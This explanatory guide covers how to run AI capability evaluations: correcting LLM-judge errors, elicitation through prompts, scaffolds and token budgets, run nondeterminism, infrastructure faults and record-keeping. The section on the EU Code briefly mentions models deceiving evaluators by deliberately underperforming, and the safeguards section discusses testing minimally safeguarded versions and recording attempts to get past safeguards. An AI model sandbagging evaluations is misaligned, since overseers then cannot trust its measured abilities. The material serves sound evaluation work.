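This judge's kappa is 0, because it agrees with the experts no more often than chance would predict. If the experts consider 120 of 200 answers good, a different judge that passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones would pass 114 of the 120 and 8 of the other 80. It would agree with the experts on 186 answers, or 93%. Chance alone would give 52% agreement, so its kappa is 0.85.

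If the error rates stay the same but only 5% of the answers are good, kappa falls to 0.45. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a kappa measured on easy tasks holds for hard ones, and should report the two error rates as well.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If *p* is the true success rate, the judge in this example reports on average:

reported rate = 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

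A model with a true success rate of 60% would score 61%, because the judge's errors nearly cancel. Among 200 answers, the judge would wrongly fail 6 of the 120 good ones and wrongly pass 8 of the 80 bad ones. A model with a true success rate of 20% would score 27%, because it gives more bad answers that the judge can pass by mistake. The measured gap between the two models would therefore be 34 points instead of 40. A model that never succeeds would still score 10%, which could cause a false alarm in a test for a dangerous ability.

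Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.10) / 0.85

This correction turns 61% back into 60% and 27% back into 20%. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations typically report the uncorrected score without a confidence interval.

The corrected score has extra uncertainty because the evaluator has only estimated the grader's error rates. If those estimates come from a separate set of 60 good and 40 bad answers, the standard error of the corrected 60% on 200 independent tasks is about 5.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a perfect grader. Both would be larger if the tasks were grouped in families.

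The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the answers used to check it and the answers it scores. Suppose the insurer's new model writes more polished letters, and the judge passes 20% of that model's bad answers instead of 10%. The new model's true success rate is 58% and the older model's is 60%, but the judge passes 63.5% of the new model's answers and 61% of the older model's. If the evaluator applies the older model's correction to both, the results are 63% and 60%, so the worse model appears to be 3 points ahead.

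*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about such false results when two models are nearly tied. It says evaluators should justify using one correction for several models and recommends reporting, for each model, the share of good answers passed plus the share of bad answers failed, minus 1. This value is 0.85 for the older model and 0.75 for the new one. A clear difference between models is a strong warning against a shared correction. But equal values are not enough to justify one, because the value stays the same if the judge passes 5 percentage points more of both the good and the bad answers from one model.

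### Prediction-powered inference

The International Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge scores with a few expert labels. Suppose the evaluator has 1,100 independent answers from one model:

1. The judge scores all 1,100.
2. Experts label 100 of them, drawn at random, without seeing the judge's scores.
3. On those 100, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the experts' (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and averages the differences. If the judge wrongly passed 4 answers and wrongly failed 3, the average is (3 − 4)/100, or −1 point.
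4. The evaluator adds this average to the judge's pass rate on the other 1,000 answers. If that rate is 61%, the estimate is 60%.

The standard error combines the uncertainty of both parts:

SE = √( variance of the judge's scores / 1,000 + variance of the differences / 100 )

Here it is 3.1 points. With the 100 expert labels alone, it would be 4.9 points, and reaching 3.1 without the judge would take about 250 labels.

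The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, because the labelled answers show its average error on this set. The experts must be right, though, and they must label a random sample. If they labelled only the letters that looked doubtful, the average in the third step would be wrong for the rest. Comparing two models requires labelled answers from both.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. If this judge passed answers by tossing a coin, the standard error would be 7.2 points. The evaluator should therefore compare the resulting interval with the one from the expert labels alone, or use a version of the method that gives a weak judge less weight.

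### Separating a judge's bias from noise

A corrected average does not explain why a judge and the experts disagree. The UK AI Security Institute's framework for studying this, by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, uses a regression that estimates the effects of the graders and the models together. In a simple version:

score = baseline + leniency of the grader + quality of the model + extra effect of this grader with this model

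For scores from 1 to 10, the regression places each answer on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-off points between the scores. The method is Bayesian, so it estimates a range of plausible values for each effect.

The leniency term shows whether the judge generally gives higher or lower scores than people do. A judge that is equally strict with both of the insurer's models may still rank them correctly, but it could put the new model on the wrong side of 50%. The last term can reveal self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model. To look for it, the evaluator needs at least two judges from different model families, and preferably human scores too, because a high score from a related judge may mean only that the answer is good.

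Further terms can account for task difficulty and answer length. If a judge's scores rise more steeply with length than the experts' scores do, the judge is probably biased towards long answers.

Dubois and colleagues also use the regression to interpret measures of agreement. In one example, agreement between human graders and judges was worse than chance. It rose substantially when the researchers adjusted for each grader's general leniency, so the graders had mostly differed in strictness. An evaluator who finds this pattern can adjust the judge's prompt or correct its scores. If the disagreement had been random, running the judge several times would have been a better fix.

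All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to find these biases but not how large they are in real judges. With many terms and only about 50 expert labels, the estimates would also be imprecise. The insurer's evaluator could begin with terms for the grader, the model and their combination, and add one for letter length if it differs much between the two models.

### Work that is hard to score

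Even with better judges, evaluators still have an incentive to test whatever is easiest to score. Suppose letters are a fifth of the insurer's workload, and the evaluator drops them because no program can grade them. If the model completes 60% of the remaining work, its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 48%, if every letter fails, to 68%, if every letter succeeds. Even exact scores on the other tasks would not let the evaluator answer the company's first question.

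The International Network treats whether to automate grading as a separate design decision. The evaluator can choose the tasks first, then find a grader for each, and spend most of the experts' hours on the tasks that programs grade worst. Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of letters that experts have to read. Where experts can't agree on a task's score, the report can give the range of their judgements and state what share of the workload such tasks represent.

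Rubrics also need checking, since a judge can apply one perfectly and still miss what the customer cares about. The experts who label the sample could also say whether they would send each letter. If they would often refuse to send letters that score 4, the rubric lacks a requirement, and the evaluator should add it before the main run.

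## Implementation: bringing out what the model can do

The insurer's evaluator has tasks, a test environment and graders, and must now decide how to set up the models. A model with a short prompt and no tools may fail a request that it would complete with clearer instructions and a spreadsheet program. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability being measured.

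Elicitation can improve a model's measured performance substantially. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

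### Why one model gets several scores

- **Prompt.** A model may misread an ambiguous request or put a correct answer in the wrong format.
- **Reasoning effort.** Users can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that more effort generally improves results and costs more, and that the trade-off depends on the field.
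- **Tools.** Without a spreadsheet program, the model has to do the sums in its text.
- **Scaffold.** On a long task, the scaffold determines which earlier steps the model can still see. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the scaffold used compaction, a way of keeping the relevant information as the record grows.
- **Attempts.** The model can write several answers and choose one. If the evaluator uses the grader to choose the best, the score becomes pass@k, which an ordinary user can't match without a grader.
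- **Budget.** A limit on tokens, time or money can end a run before the model has finished.

These settings affect one another. For example, more reasoning uses more tokens, so a model with high reasoning effort and a small token budget may use up its tokens checking every step and never finish. Results can also depend on which company hosts the model, because hosts may allow different amounts of text or run the same model at different numerical precision.

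### Matching the settings to the question

| Question | Suitable settings | What the insurer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the model can do? | The strongest prompts, tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user could reasonably use | Whether any realistic setup gets past 50% |
| How well does it do in typical use? | The prompts, tools and limits that the company's staff will have | Whether the model completes half of the work as the company will run it |
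| Which of two models is better? | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance | Whether to drop the older model |

OpenAI recommends the settings in the first and last rows. It also says that evaluators who compare models under separately optimised setups should label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

The insurer's first decision is about typical use. Elicitation still matters, since the company would correct an obviously bad prompt in its first week. But the evaluator should only use elicitation methods that the company's own staff could use. If a specialist spends a month on the prompt and the company has no such specialist, the score will be too high for this decision.

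### AISI's protocol, step by step

AISI developed its protocol because its teams' methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another. Applied to the insurer, its main practices could run in this order:

1. **Set a baseline.** The evaluator runs a plain prompt with a standard scaffold, so that there is something to measure improvements against.
2. **Choose the analysis.** For example, they could compare each new prompt with the baseline on the same tasks.
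3. **Run a pilot.** A few tasks are enough to reveal a broken tool or an unexpectedly high bill.
4. **Prevent data leakage and mismatch.** The tasks used for tuning must stay out of the final result but resemble the tasks in it.
5. **Fix glaring failures.** The model might, for instance, stop and wait for a confirmation that nobody will send.
6. **Check the use of tools.** A model that has a spreadsheet program may still try to add up a column by itself.
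7. **Work through the prompting techniques.** These include asking the model to reason step by step or to divide the task into parts.
8. **Report every result in a common format.** This includes changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't try them again.

AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft and treats its guidance on the more intuitive parts as provisional. Its post does not measure how much the protocol improves results.

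### Keeping the tuning tasks separate

Leakage can raise a score without any change in the model's ability. Suppose the evaluator tries ten prompts on all 200 tasks, with one trial each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60%. If half of the variance is luck, as assumed earlier, the best of the ten will score about 64%. The 95% interval, allowing for families, then runs from about 54% to 74% instead of 49.9% to 70.1%, and the model passes because the evaluator picked the luckiest prompt.

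The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Where possible, it wants evaluators to divide their tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

- an **exploration set** of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand;
- a **tuning set**, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings;
- a **final set**, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning and uses only for the reported result.

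The insurer's evaluator would have to divide the tasks by family. Otherwise, a prompt tuned on four spreadsheets would be tested on a very similar one in the final set. One family (5 tasks) could be used for exploration, 29 (145 tasks) for tuning and ten (50 tasks) for the final result.

If the model completes 30 of the 50, its score is still 60%, but the simple 95% interval widens from about 7 to about 14 points each way. With a within-family correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 20 points each way. If the model's true success rate is 60%, its chance of passing falls from about one in two to one in five.

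The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploration and tuning sets usually matters more. The insurer's evaluator would do better to keep all 200 tasks for the final result, as the registered plan requires, and write new ones for tuning, for example eight families of five. They should also add the chosen prompts and settings to the plan before the final run.

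With forty tuning tasks and five trials of each, an evaluator can reliably detect an improvement of about 10 points, assuming a new prompt helps equally on every task, but not a 2-point difference between two wordings. The evaluator should therefore look for clear faults and ignore small differences in wording.

### Which failures to fix, and when to stop

METR (2024) offers a way to sort the failures that remain after basic elicitation:

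| Type | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Fixes it, even if it first appears in the final run |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the tuning tasks, then accepts any that remain |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fixes it wherever it appears, or treats it as real after a reasonable attempt on the tuning tasks |

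When a spurious failure appears in the final run, METR allows the evaluator to fix it and repeat the task, fix it and continue, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success makes sense when the question is what a determined user could achieve, because that user would soon find the fix. But it would mislead the insurer, because if the model stops to ask for confirmation, the customer's letter doesn't get written.

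Under METR's rule, evaluators can stop tuning once they have dealt with all the spurious failures on the tuning tasks and addressed every major type of failure. If new types appear as they fix the old ones, addressing the five most important causes is enough. A final score well below the tuning score suggests that the prompts fit the tuning tasks too closely.

At the end, the evaluator states that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to do so. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation.

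Deciding when to stop elicitation is harder for dangerous abilities, because the result has to hold even if other people try harder than the evaluator did. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear end point. The paper considers putting in more effort than any likely attacker probably too cautious and a poor use of resources, and leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

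*When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes comparing the testers' labour and skills with those of the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but it can't match the whole open-source community. When that community publishes a better method, the contractors can adopt it as easily as the terrorists can.

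This argument implies that the team needs to keep testing after the model's release, because tests run before release can't measure how much a technique discovered a year later would add to what the model can do.

### Equal effort for competing models

Unequal tuning can make one model look better than another. For its time-horizon study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others, according to Starace. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds, but a gap between two models could still be partly due to differences in tuning.

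The insurer's evaluator can give both models the same tuning tasks, number of prompt versions, working hours, token budget and stopping rule. They should also try every improvement on both models. Otherwise, the model they tune second benefits from what they learned on the first.

Even then, a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other. Suppose the tuning tasks give these success rates:

| | Prompt tuned for the older model | Prompt tuned for the new model |
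|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 58% | 50% |
| **New model** | 54% | 62% |

The older model leads by 4 points when both models use its prompt, and the new model leads by 12 when both use the new model's prompt. When each model uses its own prompt, the new model leads by 4. If the company will adapt its prompt to whichever model it keeps, the last comparison is the relevant one. If it has hundreds of existing prompts that it won't rewrite, the first column is a better guide. The evaluator can register both prompts in advance, run both models with each in the final evaluation, and report all four results.

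### Experiments with scaffolds

Starace tested how much the scaffold matters on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He ran five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, and registered his hypotheses beforehand. He compared three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
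- **planner-actor-rater**, which divides the work between three roles played by the same model;
- **planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software fault spoiled some of the Claude runs. The first two columns of figures exclude these runs, and the last includes them as failures.

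| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true for the easier questions but not for the harder ones, where the most capable of the three had the largest gap between the two scaffolds.

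ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so any gap between it and another scaffold may reflect the tools as well as the scaffold's structure. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so better tools might explain much of Opus's 28-point gain.

Haiku's results are cleaner evidence that structure matters, because on the easier questions it did clearly worse with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, although the tools were the same. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, and the gaps could be different with it on.

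Changing the scaffold doesn't necessarily change which model comes first. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. New scaffolds made the scores harder to predict, but the systems' ranking stayed stable. A comparison under one scaffold may therefore show which model is best more reliably than how good each one is. Starace's results suggest more caution when two models have close scores, since one may gain much more from a new scaffold than the other.

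Scaffolds seem to matter less for tests of safety. In *Safety under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 62,808 observations from six leading models in four deployment configurations. The scaffold had only a small effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. An evaluator who puts a safety test inside an agent scaffold should therefore check whether the format has also changed, for instance from multiple choice to free text, because that change might explain what looks like an effect of the scaffold.

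A scaffold that a provider designs for its own model makes comparisons harder. To take an invented example, suppose that the organisation behind a benchmark tests one model twice on the same day and publishes both results:

- **60%** with a standard scaffold, which is the same for every provider. This is the figure to compare with other models' scores under that scaffold.
- **90%** with a scaffold that the provider designed to help this model keep track of long tasks. This figure describes what the model can do with its provider's own support.

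Both scores date from the same day, so the 30-point difference between them does not show progress over time. It would also be unfair to compare the 90% with another model's score under the standard scaffold.

### Experiments with larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated networks improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

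A fixed token budget also understates what models can do on long tasks, because these need more tokens and, as AISI explains, exhaust the budget first. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, an evaluator might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

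Most tasks don't need such a large token budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some of these required 50 million. Larger budgets also helped outside cybersecurity: success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens, and the gain on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam was around 22%.

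OpenAI expects larger budgets to help most where success is easy to verify. A model can check whether it has broken into a server and try again if it hasn't. It has no such check for whether a letter is tactful, so the insurer shouldn't assume similar gains in letter writing.

A small token budget can still be the right choice. AISI caps its series on narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the cap keeps results comparable and holds success rates low enough for AISI to calculate the length of task the models can handle. The capped series can track change from one model to the next, but it understates what each model can do.

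The insurer's evaluator could run the tuning tasks with the planned budget, then with twice and four times as much. If the score levels off, a larger budget would add little. If the score is still rising, OpenAI recommends describing the result as performance under that scaffold and budget, and therefore as a lower bound on ability. If the company has already decided how much it will spend per request, that amount is the right budget for its first question, whether or not the score levels off.

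OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack costs $50 per attempt and works 10% of the time, an attacker who can recognise success will spend an average of $500 per success. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 10% success rate sounds low.

### Weak elicitation in published research

Academic papers often describe models well below the best performance available at the time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. Starace reports that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of evaluation, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models across many benchmarks. Starace attributes the gap to reporting practices.

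A paper in the audit may correctly report that one model failed with one prompt, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from this that language models in general can't do the task. Anyone using such a paper should check which model it tested, with what reasoning effort and tools, and whether the researchers tried to improve the result.

### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.2 of the AI Office's Code of Practice commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them during the evaluation, for example by deliberately doing badly. The Code's examples include adapting the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and the computing power available while the model works, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further.

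The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. Their elicitation must also at least match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools in products that the provider plans or is considering. For example, a provider that intends to sell a coding agent can't rely on tests of the model without the agent's scaffolds and tools.

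The Code doesn't say how to measure a criminal group's ability to bring out a model's capabilities, so a signatory has to justify its own estimate. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies' published practices with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported elicitation methods such as tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of such methods in what Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published. These companies may have done more than they published, but outsiders couldn't tell whether their low scores reflected weak models or weak elicitation.

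### Choosing and recording the state of the safeguards

Safeguards, which make a model refuse harmful requests or block its answers, can hide what the model is able to do. Suppose a model refuses 20 of the 100 tasks in a hazardous chemistry test and completes 60 of the other 80. It scores 60% on all tasks, or 75% on those it attempted. Its ability on the full set could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have done.

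To test what the model could do in the wrong hands, the evaluator needs a version with few or no safeguards. The Code's Appendix 3.4 calls for evaluation teams to have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and for security measures to match. An outside evaluator who can only use the public service should report the number of refusals and treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

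The insurer, by contrast, needs to test the model with the ordinary safeguards on, because its staff will use it that way. A refusal to write about a customer's medical claim therefore counts as a failure, even if the model could have written an excellent letter.

The International Network advises evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off and why. If anyone tried to get past the safeguards, evaluators should also describe the attempt and its effect. They should note the date as well, because a provider may adjust the safeguards on its online service without renaming the model. A later rise in the score could then come from fewer refusals rather than a more capable model.

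## Execution: running the evaluation and keeping records

The insurer's evaluator has now registered the plan, tested the software and chosen the prompts. The full run has 2,000 trials. If they all start at once, the evaluator may not discover a fault until most of the budget is spent.

### The order of a run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until the evaluation works, and only then starting the full run. For the insurer, the order could be:

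1. **Run a few tasks.** Five trials are enough to show whether the files load, the tools respond, the grader returns a score and the log captures everything.
2. **Run a pilot at full speed.** The evaluator runs the 40 tuning tasks once with each model, with as many trials in parallel as in the full run. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, may only take effect under that load. The pilot also predicts the cost: if 80 trials cost $120, then 2,000 will cost about $3,000.
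3. **Check the served model.** Its score on a public benchmark should be close to the published one.
4. **Freeze the protocol.** The evaluator records the final version of the code and adds any last changes to the registered plan.
5. **Start the full run**, with the two models' trials mixed in random order.
6. **Log every deviation.** An entry might read: "Tuesday, 14:10. The mail server's disk filled up and 12 trials stopped. We enlarged the disk and reran all 12. Nobody had seen any scores."

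The pilot uses the tuning tasks so that the final 200 stay unseen.

### Checking the served model

A model may perform worse through an online service than it did in the provider's own tests. The International Network lists possible causes, including compressed weights, bugs in the software that runs the model, and changes on the provider's side. Such faults are a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves.

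Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found that every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting from the intermediary relaying the requests, so a model performed the same at all three effort levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one, which is a problem because evaluators most want to test new models.

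The insurer's own tasks have no published scores to compare with, so the evaluator needs a public benchmark on which the provider has reported a result, and should copy the provider's prompt format. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on a set of science questions with one common prompt style and 81.3% with another. An evaluator could easily mistake a gap like that for a fault in the service. Modern reasoning models seem less sensitive to the prompt on simple benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

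This check only catches large faults. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and it varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. A 3-point gap from the published score therefore means little, but a 15-point gap needs an explanation before the full run starts.

### Why the same test gives different scores

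Models normally choose each token at random from the likely ones, so their answers differ between trials, and repeated trials show by how much. Answers often differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the most probable token and should write the same text every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. When one model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, it produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

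The differences start with rounding. Computers round each sum, so the order of additions can matter. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of its additions depends on the batch size. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one is more probable, and the rest of the text may then differ.

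With software that keeps the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The method is slower. In a separate speed test, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Users of a hosted service can't install such software.

Rounding errors are larger when the server stores numbers with fewer digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In a common 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in the 16-bit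 format had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel computations. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a server that receives exactly the same batch returns exactly the same output. Under either explanation, the practical advice is the same. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs at a temperature above zero, or using the 32-bit format for a single run at temperature zero.

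Small differences between runs can grow more in agent evaluations, because each action affects what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for 60,000 trials in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

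Setting the temperature to zero didn't make these agents more consistent. For one of them, the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 point, but the average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, also used a temperature of zero, and 113 of its 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs that should have been identical. At that rate, about 23 of the insurer's 200 tasks would change, although the total score would move less because some tasks would go from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

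### Memory, time and silent changes

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. The strictest setting stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no cap.

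| Resource limit | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly helped by preventing crashes. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agent could also now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code, while others code the mathematics themselves and need much less. A strict memory limit therefore favours the second approach.

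The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw scores move in the same direction with several Claude models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises evaluators to give each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the trial stops. The insurer's evaluator could guarantee 2 gigabytes and stop a trial at 6, after checking in the pilot that scores are similar at both values.

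Time limits can cause a similar problem, because a slow service leaves the model less time to work. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect. Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several days and times of day.

The service may also change during a run without notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) disclosed that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, and Anthropic took too long to notice the problems. An evaluator who tested an older Claude model in July and a newer one in late August could have mistaken the bugs' effects for flaws in the newer model.

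Mixing the two models' trials prevents this error if the fault affects both models equally. To detect a fault, the evaluator can also repeat the 40 tuning tasks every day of the run. If each task gets one trial and half of the variance is due to luck, two days' scores can differ by about 15 points by chance. This check, too, will therefore reveal only a serious fault.

### Trials that the infrastructure spoils

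Suppose that the evaluator runs each of the 200 tasks once. The new model completes 120, and ten other trials stop because of infrastructure faults. Nobody knows whether the model would have completed those ten, so they are missing data. The score depends on how the evaluator treats them:

| Treatment | Score | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 120/200 = 60% | The faults had nothing to do with the model or the task |
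| Drop them | 120/190 = 63.2% | The faults mostly hit trials that would have failed anyway |
| Rerun them | About 63% if they are typical tasks | The evaluator picks trials to rerun because they failed |

If the provider rejected ten requests at random, the model would probably have completed about six of those tasks, so 60% is too low. But if the model caused the crashes by loading an entire customer database into memory, most of the ten would probably have failed anyway, so 63.2% is too high. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

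When the cause is unclear, the evaluator can report the full range. The ten trials could have added between zero and ten successes, so the score lies between 60% and 65%, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Readers can do the same calculation for published results. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems in its evaluations of o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

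How to treat failed requests also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a failure if it still didn't succeed, because it wanted to measure the effect of unreliable hosts. For its public results on models, it normally clears all errors before reporting a score. The insurer might want to count rejected requests as failures if its own staff will use the same service and have no way to retry.

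Faults can also affect one model more than the other. If all ten occur in the new model's trials, counting them as failures could lower its score by up to 5 points relative to the older model's. For the paired comparison, the evaluator should rerun the ten trials or leave out those tasks for both models.

### Why rerunning only failures inflates the score

Rerunning only the failures inflates the score, because it can turn unlucky failures into successes but leaves lucky successes in place. If half of the variance is luck, as assumed earlier, rerunning all 80 failures would raise the expected score from 60% to 72%. The higher figure is the model's pass@2, not its ordinary success rate. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% when a success on any of five attempts counted.

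The same bias can arise when an evaluator only wants to correct faults. Suppose a quarter of the trials contain a warning about a slow response, 30 of the 120 successes and 20 of the 80 failures. The evaluator looks for problems only among the failures, finds the 20 warnings and reruns those trials. About six now succeed, and the score rises to 63%. If the evaluator had also rerun the 30 successes that had the warning, about six of them would have failed, and the score would have stayed at 60%.

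The rule for reruns should therefore depend on the fault, not the score. A program can search every log for the same error messages and list the trials to rerun before anyone sees which ones passed. The insurer's plan already requires a rerun when the test environment fails. It should also limit reruns, for example to three. Without a limit, a model that often runs out of memory would keep getting new attempts until it happened to choose an approach that used less.

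### What to record

The International Network recommends keeping the full logs, because a summary score is not enough to interpret or reproduce a result. Evaluators can use each record in the table to answer a question that may come up months later.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, and the date and time of each trial | Did the trial take place while the service had a known fault? |
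| Provider, and any intermediary | Could the host explain a difference from someone else's score? |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, time and memory | Did both models work under the same conditions? |
| Code version and container image | Did this run contain a bug that someone found later? |
| Prompts exactly as sent | Did the model receive the instructions in the plan? |
| Tokens, cost and duration | What would a repeat cost, and did any answers end early? |
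| Purpose of the run: debugging, tuning or final | Which runs belong in the reported score? |
| Errors, retries and reruns | How many trials are missing, and why? |
| Raw transcripts and final files | Did the model do the task, and would a corrected grader change the score? |

The purpose of a run is easy to leave out of its record because everyone on the team knows it at the time. A year later, a colleague who finds six folders of results may include a debugging run by mistake or choose the run with the best score.

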